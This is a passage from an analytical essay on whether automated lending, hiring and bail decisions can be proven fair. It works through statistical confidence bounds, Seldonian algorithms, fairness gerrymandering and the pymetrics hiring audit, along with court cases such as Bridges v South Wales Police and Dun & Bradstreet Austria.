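The auditor therefore needs 3,506 people from each group who would repay, but only 1,000 of the lender's applicants from group B would. Even with 3,506 from each group, the auditor could guarantee a gap below 5 points only if the measured gap were zero.

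Suppose the auditor treats all 7,000 creditworthy applicants as a random sample of the people who might apply in future, and somehow knows which of the refused ones would have repaid. The same steps give a margin of 1.9 points for group A and 4.7 for group B. Since the measured rates are equal, the auditor can guarantee a gap below 6.6 points. Other calculations from the same data allow a stronger promise:

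| Method | Repayers needed from each group for a 5-point margin | Margin with the lender's 6,000 and 1,000 repayers |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, one group at a time | 3,506 | 6.6 points |
| Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the gap itself | 1,476 | 4.6 points |
| The usual approximation, with rates of 90% | 277 | 2.0 points |

The middle method is just as rigorous as the first. It gives a smaller margin because both groups' estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong in opposite directions at once. The usual approximation, the 1.96 formula, gives an even smaller margin because it uses the measured rates. A rate near 90% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%, and the margin from Hoeffding's inequality has to be wide enough for either.

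The approximation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for 1,000 people but not for 20. If the lender approved all 20 repayers in a small sample, the formula would give a margin of error of zero for that group, as if its true rate were certain to be 100%. A group with a true rate of 90% would produce the same result about 12% of the time. The approximation is probably fine for the lender's figures, but an auditor who uses it should call the result an estimate of the risk, not a strict bound.

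### Models that must pass a test

A lender could train a model, test it and throw it away if it fails. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this rule into the training program. The user supplies a measure g that is above zero when a model is unacceptable, and a tolerated risk δ. For a 5-point limit, g would be the gap in true positive rates minus 0.05. If a(D) is what the program returns when trained on data D, the program must satisfy

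Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

It does this as follows:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a single candidate model that is accurate and seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence limit on g. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it answers "no solution found".

The researchers call such programs Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They call a program quasi-Seldonian if it relies on an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true, such as the usual approximation.

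The researchers tested Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian programs on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using scores from nine entrance exams to predict grades in the first three semesters of university. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new programs kept the difference between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. In a second experiment, the programs predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0 under each of five fairness definitions, including equal opportunity and equalized odds. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian programs reliably met all five, without a significant loss of accuracy. Two existing fairness tools, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one.

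Those programs had plenty of data, but the invented lender would have only 3,000 repayers from group A and 500 from group B if it set aside half its records for the test. Even if it applied Hoeffding's inequality to the gap itself, the margin would be 6.6 points, so the program would return "no solution found" for a model with no measured gap. With the usual approximation, the margin would be 2.8 points, and a model with a measured gap of up to 2.2 points would pass.

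The guarantee limits the chance that the program returns an unfair model, not the share of unfair models among those it returns. Suppose 100 lenders have such poor data that every candidate model is unfair. Up to about five lenders could still get a model that passes by luck, and all of those models would be unfair. Lucky passes would be more likely if lenders kept trying new models until one passed. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier draft, acknowledges that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a learning program will never misbehave.

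"No solution found" is a safe answer only if the fallback is safe. Thomas and colleagues also simulated a patient with diabetes, and their program kept the patient's current insulin rule until it had strong evidence that a new one wouldn't cause more low blood sugar. A lender without an approved model would probably go back to its loan officers, whose decisions may never have passed such a test.

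### Too many groups to check

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of four groups: black men, black women, white men and white women. It approves all the black men and all the white women, and nobody else. Half of the applicants of each race get loans, as do half of each sex. An auditor who compared approval rates by race and then by sex would find no gap, even though the lender refused every black woman and every white man.

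Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to define fairness gerrymandering, named after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They found similar though less extreme patterns when they applied standard methods to real data. A 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that common corrections, including reweighting and adjusting decisions afterwards, often satisfy a fairness criterion for each trait separately but violate it for combinations of traits.

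The number of groups to test grows quickly as traits are combined. With ten yes-or-no traits, a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait, which gives 59,048 groups besides the whole population. If an auditor tested each group at the 5% level, a fair model would produce about 2,950 false alarms. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk among all the tests.

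Measuring the rates of all 59,048 groups to within 2.5 points takes about 11,700 people in each group by Hoeffding's inequality, only 3.3 times as many as for two groups. But some combinations may have only a handful of members anywhere. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Under their definition, a one-point gap for half the population counts as slightly worse than a 40-point gap for 1% of it. Some allowance for size is unavoidable when the data are limited, but it gives the smallest groups very little protection.

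An imperfect model cannot treat every possible set of people equally, because it is unfair to the set of everyone it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that can be defined by a reasonably simple rule about protected traits.

Even then, finding the worst-treated group can take a computer too long to be practical. Kearns and colleagues proved that this task is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which here means finding a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions from people's protected traits slightly better than a trivial guess. If a lender refuses black women over 50 unusually often, the rule "black, female and over 50" helps predict refusals, and any rule that predicts refusals identifies a group that the lender refuses unusually often. Computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that always solves this learning problem, even for rules that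 only join traits with "and".

With ten traits, a computer can check all 59,048 groups directly. With 40 traits, there are more than ten billion billion groups, too many to check one by one. An auditor can instead use ordinary machine learning software to search for a badly treated group, which Kearns and colleagues found works well in practice. If the software finds one, anyone can confirm the gap by counting, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such group exists, because the software may have missed one.

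The same search can help train a fairer model. Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which a learner proposes a model, an auditor finds the group that the model treats worst, and the learner adjusts. They tried it on data about local crime rates with 18 protected attributes, and brought false positive rates close together across a very large class of groups while keeping useful accuracy. The method produces a mixture of models, and the user draws one at random for each decision. This raises the same worry about arbitrariness as choosing between equally accurate models.

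### When the applicants change

Suppose the lender approves 95% of the creditworthy people in group B who live in the city and 70% of those who live in the countryside. If 80% live in the city, it approves 90% overall, the same as in group A. If it then opens rural branches and the rural share rises to 40%, the rate for group B falls to 85%, 5 points below group A's, even though the lender still treats each kind of applicant as it did before.

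The lender can allow for this in advance if it knows how far the mix might move. If the rural share will stay below 40% and nothing else changes, the gap will stay below 5 points. The lender can also use a more general rule without knowing what will change. If at most 3% of each group's creditworthy applicants are replaced by people of some other kind, each true positive rate can move by at most 3 points. A lender that has shown a gap below 2 points can therefore promise that it will stay below 8.

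*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a guarantee by Giguere and colleagues that extends the pass-or-no-model test to populations whose demographic makeup changes. The user states what share of the future population each demographic group will make up, either exactly or as a range, and the program returns a model only if its test shows with enough confidence that the model will be fair there. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an upper limit on how much a gap between groups can grow in any population within a set distance of the original one. In its example, a model that predicts incomes from 2014 data on US states can become both less accurate and less equal in its selection rates when applied to 2018 data.

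A third method, in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022), calculates an upper limit on a model's errors for every population that lies within a set distance of the training data and has equal base rates across groups. If no population meets both conditions, the method can't provide a certificate. The invented lender would have this problem because its groups repay at rates of 75% and 50%.

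Each of these guarantees depends on a limit that somebody has to assume, and nobody can prove that next year's applicants will stay within it. A recession could change the mix of applicants within weeks, so the lender also needs to monitor its decisions. If it tests for a gap every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. If its 10,000 applications arrive evenly over the year, only about 83 creditworthy people from group B apply each month, and the margin of error for the gap in true positive rates is about 7 percentage points. Monthly checks would catch a sudden collapse, but a slow drift might take most of a year to show, and the lender would learn about repayments even later.

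### The pymetrics study

The best evidence on how a tested system behaves in use comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022. About 3.4 million people applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them very large.

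The games measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. It then recommended applicants whose play resembled the employees'. On average, it recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) described correcting each of its algorithms for bias to comply with the EEOC's rules. In 2020 it had paid for an outside audit through a university grant, before the auditors delivered any findings. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes the audit and reports that pymetrics passed. The auditors examined the code behind seven completed models, and one of those models together with its data. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly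 and did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors fed it manipulated training data but couldn't get a biased model past the test. A second employee also had to review each model before launch.

Taken together, the real applications also pass. The software recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But an employer fills one position at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted adverse impact only where a group failed the four-fifths rule and its difference from the best group was statistically significant. For significance they used

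z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the best group and the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and q is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants and 20 of 50 black applicants. The ratio is 0.67 and z is 2.5, so this is adverse impact. If only ten black applicants had applied and four had succeeded, the ratio would be the same but z would be 1.3, and the position would not count.

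With hundreds of positions to test, some would cross that line by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It sorts the m results from the least likely to be chance to the most likely, and compares the k-th with a limit of 5% × k/m. It accepts every result up to the last one that meets its limit. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%. The results were:

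| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| With adverse impact, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| With adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

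Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from black applicants. If the models had recommended these applications at the highest rate for any group, 11,513 more would have succeeded. The shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against black women. That figure is not directly comparable with the 25.9%, because the researchers compared black women with the most successful of a larger set of groups, which tends to produce lower ratios.

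Pooling can easily hide all this. Suppose equal numbers of black and white people apply for each of four jobs, and each job has its own model. Three of the models recommend 56% of black and 58% of white applicants, and the fourth recommends 42% and 60%. The pooled rates are 52.5% and 58.5%, close to the real ones. The pooled ratio is 0.90, but the ratio for the fourth job is 0.70. Bommasani and colleagues point out that official guidance on New York's hiring law appears to tell auditors to merge data across positions and even employers.

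However, testing positions separately will miss some real disparities. At a position with 30 black and 100 white applicants, a gap in selection rates has to reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant.

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask. The researchers didn't try to guess it. They expect their figures to understate the harm because they left out affected people who didn't give their race, as well as positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave theirs. These omissions are a good reason to think the number of people affected is too low. It is less clear whether the 10.6% is too high or too low, because people who give their race may play the games differently from people who don't.

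The study doesn't establish illegal discrimination, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

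The study also found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent, a problem that no test of a single position could detect. They are higher partly because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, and rejections looked independent.

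Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people who applied to jobs like those they had already chosen would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### Why the models passed before launch

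Pooling explains why earlier summaries of the real applications showed no problem. The study supports this directly, because the same data pass when pooled and fail when analyzed separately. Pooling doesn't explain the gap between design and use, because pymetrics tested each model separately before launch.

For that test, pymetrics assembled a group of past players for each model, typically more than 10,000 with equal numbers from each racial group, instead of using people who had applied for the job. Wilson and colleagues warned that the results could be misleading if this group didn't resemble the real applicants. For example, applicants for a trading job in London may differ from a worldwide pool of players in ways that affect black and white applicants unequally. Such differences are probably an important part of the explanation, but Bommasani and colleagues didn't compare the test groups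 with the applicants, so their study doesn't establish this. Some models may also have passed narrowly, and a slight change in the applicants could lower a ratio of 0.81 in the test to below 0.8.

Race was not an input, so any racial difference in the recommendations must come from differences in how people played the games. Why they played differently is unknown. In Smith's (2026) interview, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bana guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk-taking by having people inflate balloons that may pop, and she noted that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. She also suggested that pymetrics trained its models on employees who were not very diverse, but the researchers couldn't observe this. She said the study contains no causal evidence.

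Monitoring should have caught the failures whatever their cause. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics said it tested its models on real applicants after launch and replaced any that failed. The auditors treated this as a reasonable safeguard against an unrepresentative test group, but they didn't check it because that was outside their audit's scope. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics managed its models, so they can't tell whether it missed the failures in the 82 positions or found some of them and replaced the models later.

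Bana advises employers to run their own check for each position by letting a random subset of applicants through, regardless of what the software recommends, and seeing how they do. Employers would have to repeat this regularly, because the work may change even if the model doesn't.

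## Whether a significant decision can be shown to be fair

Each kind of proof described so far establishes something exact about a program, a sample or a set of past decisions. Getting from there to "this decision is fair" takes an argument with six premises:

1. Fairness for this kind of decision has an exact criterion.
2. That criterion is the right one.
3. Somebody can observe the facts it refers to.
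4. The evidence concerns the people about whom the organisation will decide.
5. The proof covers the whole decision, including what staff do with the score.
6. Someone independent can check it.

A lottery for school places comes close to satisfying all six premises. Suppose 300 children apply for 100 places, and the criterion is that each child has the same one-in-three chance. Nobody has to predict anything, the school knows exactly who the applicants are, and the draw leaves staff almost nothing to decide. If the school commits to its random number beforehand, any parent can check the result. The second premise is the weakest, because a family with an older child at the school may think it has a better claim, and children whose parents missed the deadline have no chance.

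The school can prove that the chances were equal, but the results may still look unfair. If 60 of the children belong to one group, about 20 of them should get places. In roughly one draw in seven, only 16 or fewer will get places, which puts the group's selection rate below four-fifths of the other children's.

In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) call lotteries and queues "pooling" and recommend considering them before building any system that sorts people. Pooling makes sense when the available data can hardly separate the deserving from the rest. It would work badly for the invented lender, because 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants would not repay.

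### An exact criterion, and the right one

Some decisions have an exact criterion for fairness. When a city gives heating grants to every household below an income limit, a decision is fair if it applies the limit correctly. Mathematicians have proposed many exact criteria for lending and hiring, but courts have mostly declined to adopt one.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed how European courts decide whether a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. Judges rarely set a threshold and prefer phrases such as "considerably more". In one case, a court accepted 80% women among the people affected as enough, while an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought 60% would probably be too few. In another case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a two-year employment requirement, and the court considered the difference too small.

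These cases also use different measures. Only a third of the people the lender refuses belong to group B, far below 80%. But the gap between its approval rates is 25 percentage points, about three times the gap that the court dismissed. The lawyers for the lender and the applicants would each cite the figure that helps their side.

Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is deliberate and mostly good, since how serious a gap is depends on the harm, the group and its history. They want organisations to report one standard measure and judges to interpret it. The measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals, both overall and within categories such as income. Overall, Group B makes up 33% of the lender's refusals and 14% of its approvals. Among low earners it makes up 60% of both, and among high earners 7% of both. A judge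 would then have to decide whether income justifies the overall gap.

The second premise is harder to defend. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a court choosing between three tools for bail decisions. The first is fairly accurate but overstates the risk for black and male defendants. The second makes slightly more errors but spreads them equally across groups. The third is as accurate as the first and spreads its errors as equally as the second, but requires more sensitive personal data. They complain that regulators list accuracy, equality and privacy as goals without ranking them, then criticise developers for falling short on any one of them. Where no law sets the priorities, Bambauer and Zarsky would accept almost any conscientious, well-considered choice as "fair enough", provided the system isn't needlessly bad in some other respect.

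This is a reasonable way to treat developers, who can't comply with a ranking that nobody has made. It also gives them something they can prove, since a lender can produce minutes of the meeting where it weighed the options. But a lender can weigh the options and still choose badly, and the people it refuses took no part in the meeting. Wachter and colleagues fear that developers left to choose will pick the measures most favourable to themselves.

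A careful lender could also choose a criterion that conflicts with the aims of the law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, and recommend criteria that don't treat existing inequality as a neutral starting point, such as equal selection rates. The lender achieves equal true positive rates, but this criterion takes recorded repayment as the standard even if past discrimination affected who could repay. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that whether to predict at all, which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy are also value judgements.

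The second premise therefore holds best where a legislature has already chosen the criterion, as with the heating grants. Someone who thinks the income limit is unfair is objecting to the law. For bail, lending and hiring, people who know all the facts can still disagree about the criterion.

### What anyone can observe, and about whom

An auditor can check the heating grants by looking up a sample of incomes. The lender's criterion depends on repayment, which nobody can observe for the people it refused, although the lender can get some of the missing evidence by making loans at random. Bail decisions are harder to check because a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether he would have reoffended, and few judges would release people at random to find out. Court records also show arrests rather than the crimes the judge is interested in.

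Even for people whom a judge releases, the answer can depend on how long researchers track them. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tested whether COMPAS scores fully account for racial differences in reoffending. Over short periods, black and white defendants in the same risk group reoffended at similar rates. After about nine months, a significant difference appeared in the low-risk group. An auditor who stopped at six months could honestly report no gap. Hiring has a more basic problem because employers often disagree about what makes a good employee.

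The fourth premise is easy to satisfy for decisions already made. The lender's approval rates cover all 10,000 applicants, so they have no sampling error. A promise about next year's applicants assumes that they will be similar to past ones, and the pymetrics hiring models passed their tests before launch but failed for some positions once in use. European judges apply a similar premise. According to Wachter and colleagues, the Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to the whole of Germany.

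### The staff who act on the score

Suppose the lender has proved that its model approves 90% of creditworthy people in each group. A loan officer then reviews the approvals and overturns 5% of those in group A and 15% of those in group B, without regard to who would repay. The true positive rate falls to 85.5% for group A and 76.5% for group B. The proof about the model is still correct, but the final decisions have a nine-point gap between the groups.

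Officials depart from scores systematically. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores before sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but at the same score judges were more lenient with young defendants and harsher with black defendants. Judges also relied on the scores less over time. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Bambauer and Zarsky cite similar evidence from child protection, where staff who departed from the score tended to move more black families into the high-risk category.

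Some overrides are defensible. Youth predicts reoffending, but many judges also think it makes a person less to blame, and the score doesn't measure blame. *Man and machine* (2026) also describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a very good predictor of misconduct.

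Agreement with a score doesn't show that the score had any effect. *Man and machine* reports that judges who received the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, followed its recommendations 70% of the time. But according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a randomised trial found that giving judges this assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Both findings can be true if the judges would have made most of the same decisions without the assessment.

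An organisation can address much of this by measuring final decisions instead of scores and logging every override. The Virginia judges show why it would have to keep measuring. Fully automated decisions satisfy the fifth premise most easily, so a lender could make its decisions easier to prove fair by removing the loan officer, even if she corrects mistakes. Bail decisions can't satisfy the premise this way while a judge makes the final decision.

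### A pass mark of 60%

Independent checking, the sixth premise, is technically possible for most systems, even those with secret models, but developers often check their own systems. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, show how far the resulting certificate can be relied on. Their system recognises emotions from faces and was designed for an art installation where a viewer's expression changes the course of a film. They rebuilt and improved it, then assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

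The model classifies faces as angry, fearful, calm or surprised. It classified 68.19% of the test images correctly and passed because the minimum was 60%. The researchers don't explain where that minimum came from. It is well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, but few people would want a border guard to rely on software that misclassifies nearly one face in three.

The system also passed for fairness. Its accuracy was nearly 70% for white people and 62% for African-Americans, and the researchers called the gap of 7.85 points acceptable without setting a limit. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%, more than 22 points lower than for younger people. The researchers accepted this because they couldn't find more training images and older people weren't the installation's main audience, but they noted that for other uses the problem would need fixing before certification.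 Their decision is sensible for an artwork, but a buyer who learned only that the system had "passed for fairness" could easily install it in a care home.

The exercise did improve the system. The first version's accuracy of about 54% masked an average confidence of only 27%, barely above chance. It also had no demographic data, so nobody could have compared groups. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, that they assessed their own work, and that a pass does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The certificate means that the system met limits its own developers accepted, on images they chose.

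### Who has to prove what

In most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than mathematical proof. If the evidence is missing, that side loses. The lender doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid, so its records can't show whether its true positive rate is lower for group B. On those records, whichever side has the burden of proof loses, whether that is a refused applicant trying to prove that the rate is lower or the lender trying to prove that the rates are equal.

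EU discrimination law divides the burden of proof. As Wachter and colleagues explain, the claimant must first make discrimination look likely. The organisation must then show that the protected trait did not cause the difference, or justify its rule as proportionate. Refusing to provide relevant information can be enough to shift the burden to the organisation, which helps people turned down by secret software. The harder step is noticing possible discrimination. Hearing a manager insult immigrants would give a woman reason to suspect it, but if software refuses her, she usually can't see how anyone else fared.

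The UAE's phrase "provably fair" seems to put the whole burden of proof on the organisation from the start. That would be stricter than EU law if anyone enforced it and had set a standard for that proof.

### *Bridges v South Wales Police*

The public sector equality duty, which lies between these two positions, requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The UK Judiciary's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a judgment of the Court of Appeal, applies this duty to live facial recognition. South Wales Police had scanned the faces of people in public places and compared them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges complained that the force had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was.

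The lower court had rejected this complaint, partly because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make public bodies look for such evidence.

The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He concluded that there was no ethnic bias because white people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones. The judges pointed out that he didn't know who had walked past the cameras. His percentages mean about 205 false alerts for white people and three for everyone else. If 100,000 white people and 1,000 others had passed, the others would have been almost 50% more likely to set off a false alert, but if there had been 5,000 others, they would have been much less likely to set one off. The force couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth because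 it deleted most people's data almost immediately to protect their privacy.

The manufacturer stated that its training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but it kept the details secret. The judges found the secrecy understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty. They also held that requiring two people to agree with a match before anyone acted on it was not enough, because people also misidentify faces.

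The court declared that the force had breached its duty, without finding that the software was biased. The duty requires only reasonable steps, so a public body can prove that it has complied, for example with dated test results for each group. This is much more practical than requiring provable fairness, but it is also weaker, because a body that has rigorously considered the effects on equality may decide how much weight to give them. A police force could test its software, find a bias, consider it carefully and keep using the software, although the separate bans on discrimination would still apply.

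### Explanations and trade secrets

Whereas *Bridges* concerns a public body's duty to inform itself, the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a company owes one person. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain data about her equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, despite the refusal.

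The court held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the invented lender could write, "We would have approved you if your debts had been $2,000 lower."

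The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Austria's general exemption for trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law. This supports the sixth premise, since trade secrecy no longer prevents an independent party from examining the material.

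An explanation can expose a wrong address or an absurd reason, but it shows little about how a system treats groups. Even if the lender truthfully told each refused applicant about her debts, she could not tell from her own letter that group B gets loans less often. CK also had to be persistent, as she was still trying to enforce an Austrian court's October 2019 decision in her favour when the EU court ruled in February 2025.

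### What a human decider could prove

A loan officer who decides from experience could do very little to prove that her decisions are fair. She probably can't state her criterion exactly, and even if she is sincere, the reasons she gives may not be the real ones. Nobody can give her the same file twice with only the applicant's group changed, because she would remember it. Her employer could count her approvals by group, but a bank can do that for software too.

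Bambauer and Zarsky therefore want anyone who would replace an unfair system with people to answer "compared to what?" They cite studies in which software would have reduced bias, including one of a consumer lender where machine predictions would have raised profits and eliminated the bias of human loan examiners. When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers, it found that they were biased too. If software alone has to be provably fair, organisations may go back to people, whose unfairness is harder to detect.

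There are still good reasons to demand more proof of fairness from software than from people. A model can easily be put through tests that are impossible with a loan officer. An applicant whom one officer wrongly refuses may succeed with another, but a widely used model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Several of the encouraging studies also simulated the software's decisions without including the staff who would have overridden them.

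A direct comparison would avoid that weakness. The lender could randomly send half of its applications to officers who don't see the score and the other half through the model and its usual reviewers. It could then compare the gap in approval rates between groups A and B in each half. With about 4,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B in each half, it could measure the difference between those gaps to within about five percentage points. If the gap were 35 points with the officers and 25 with the model, the lender would have strong evidence that the model had narrowed it. A refused applicant from group B could still reasonably object that a 25-point gap is too large.
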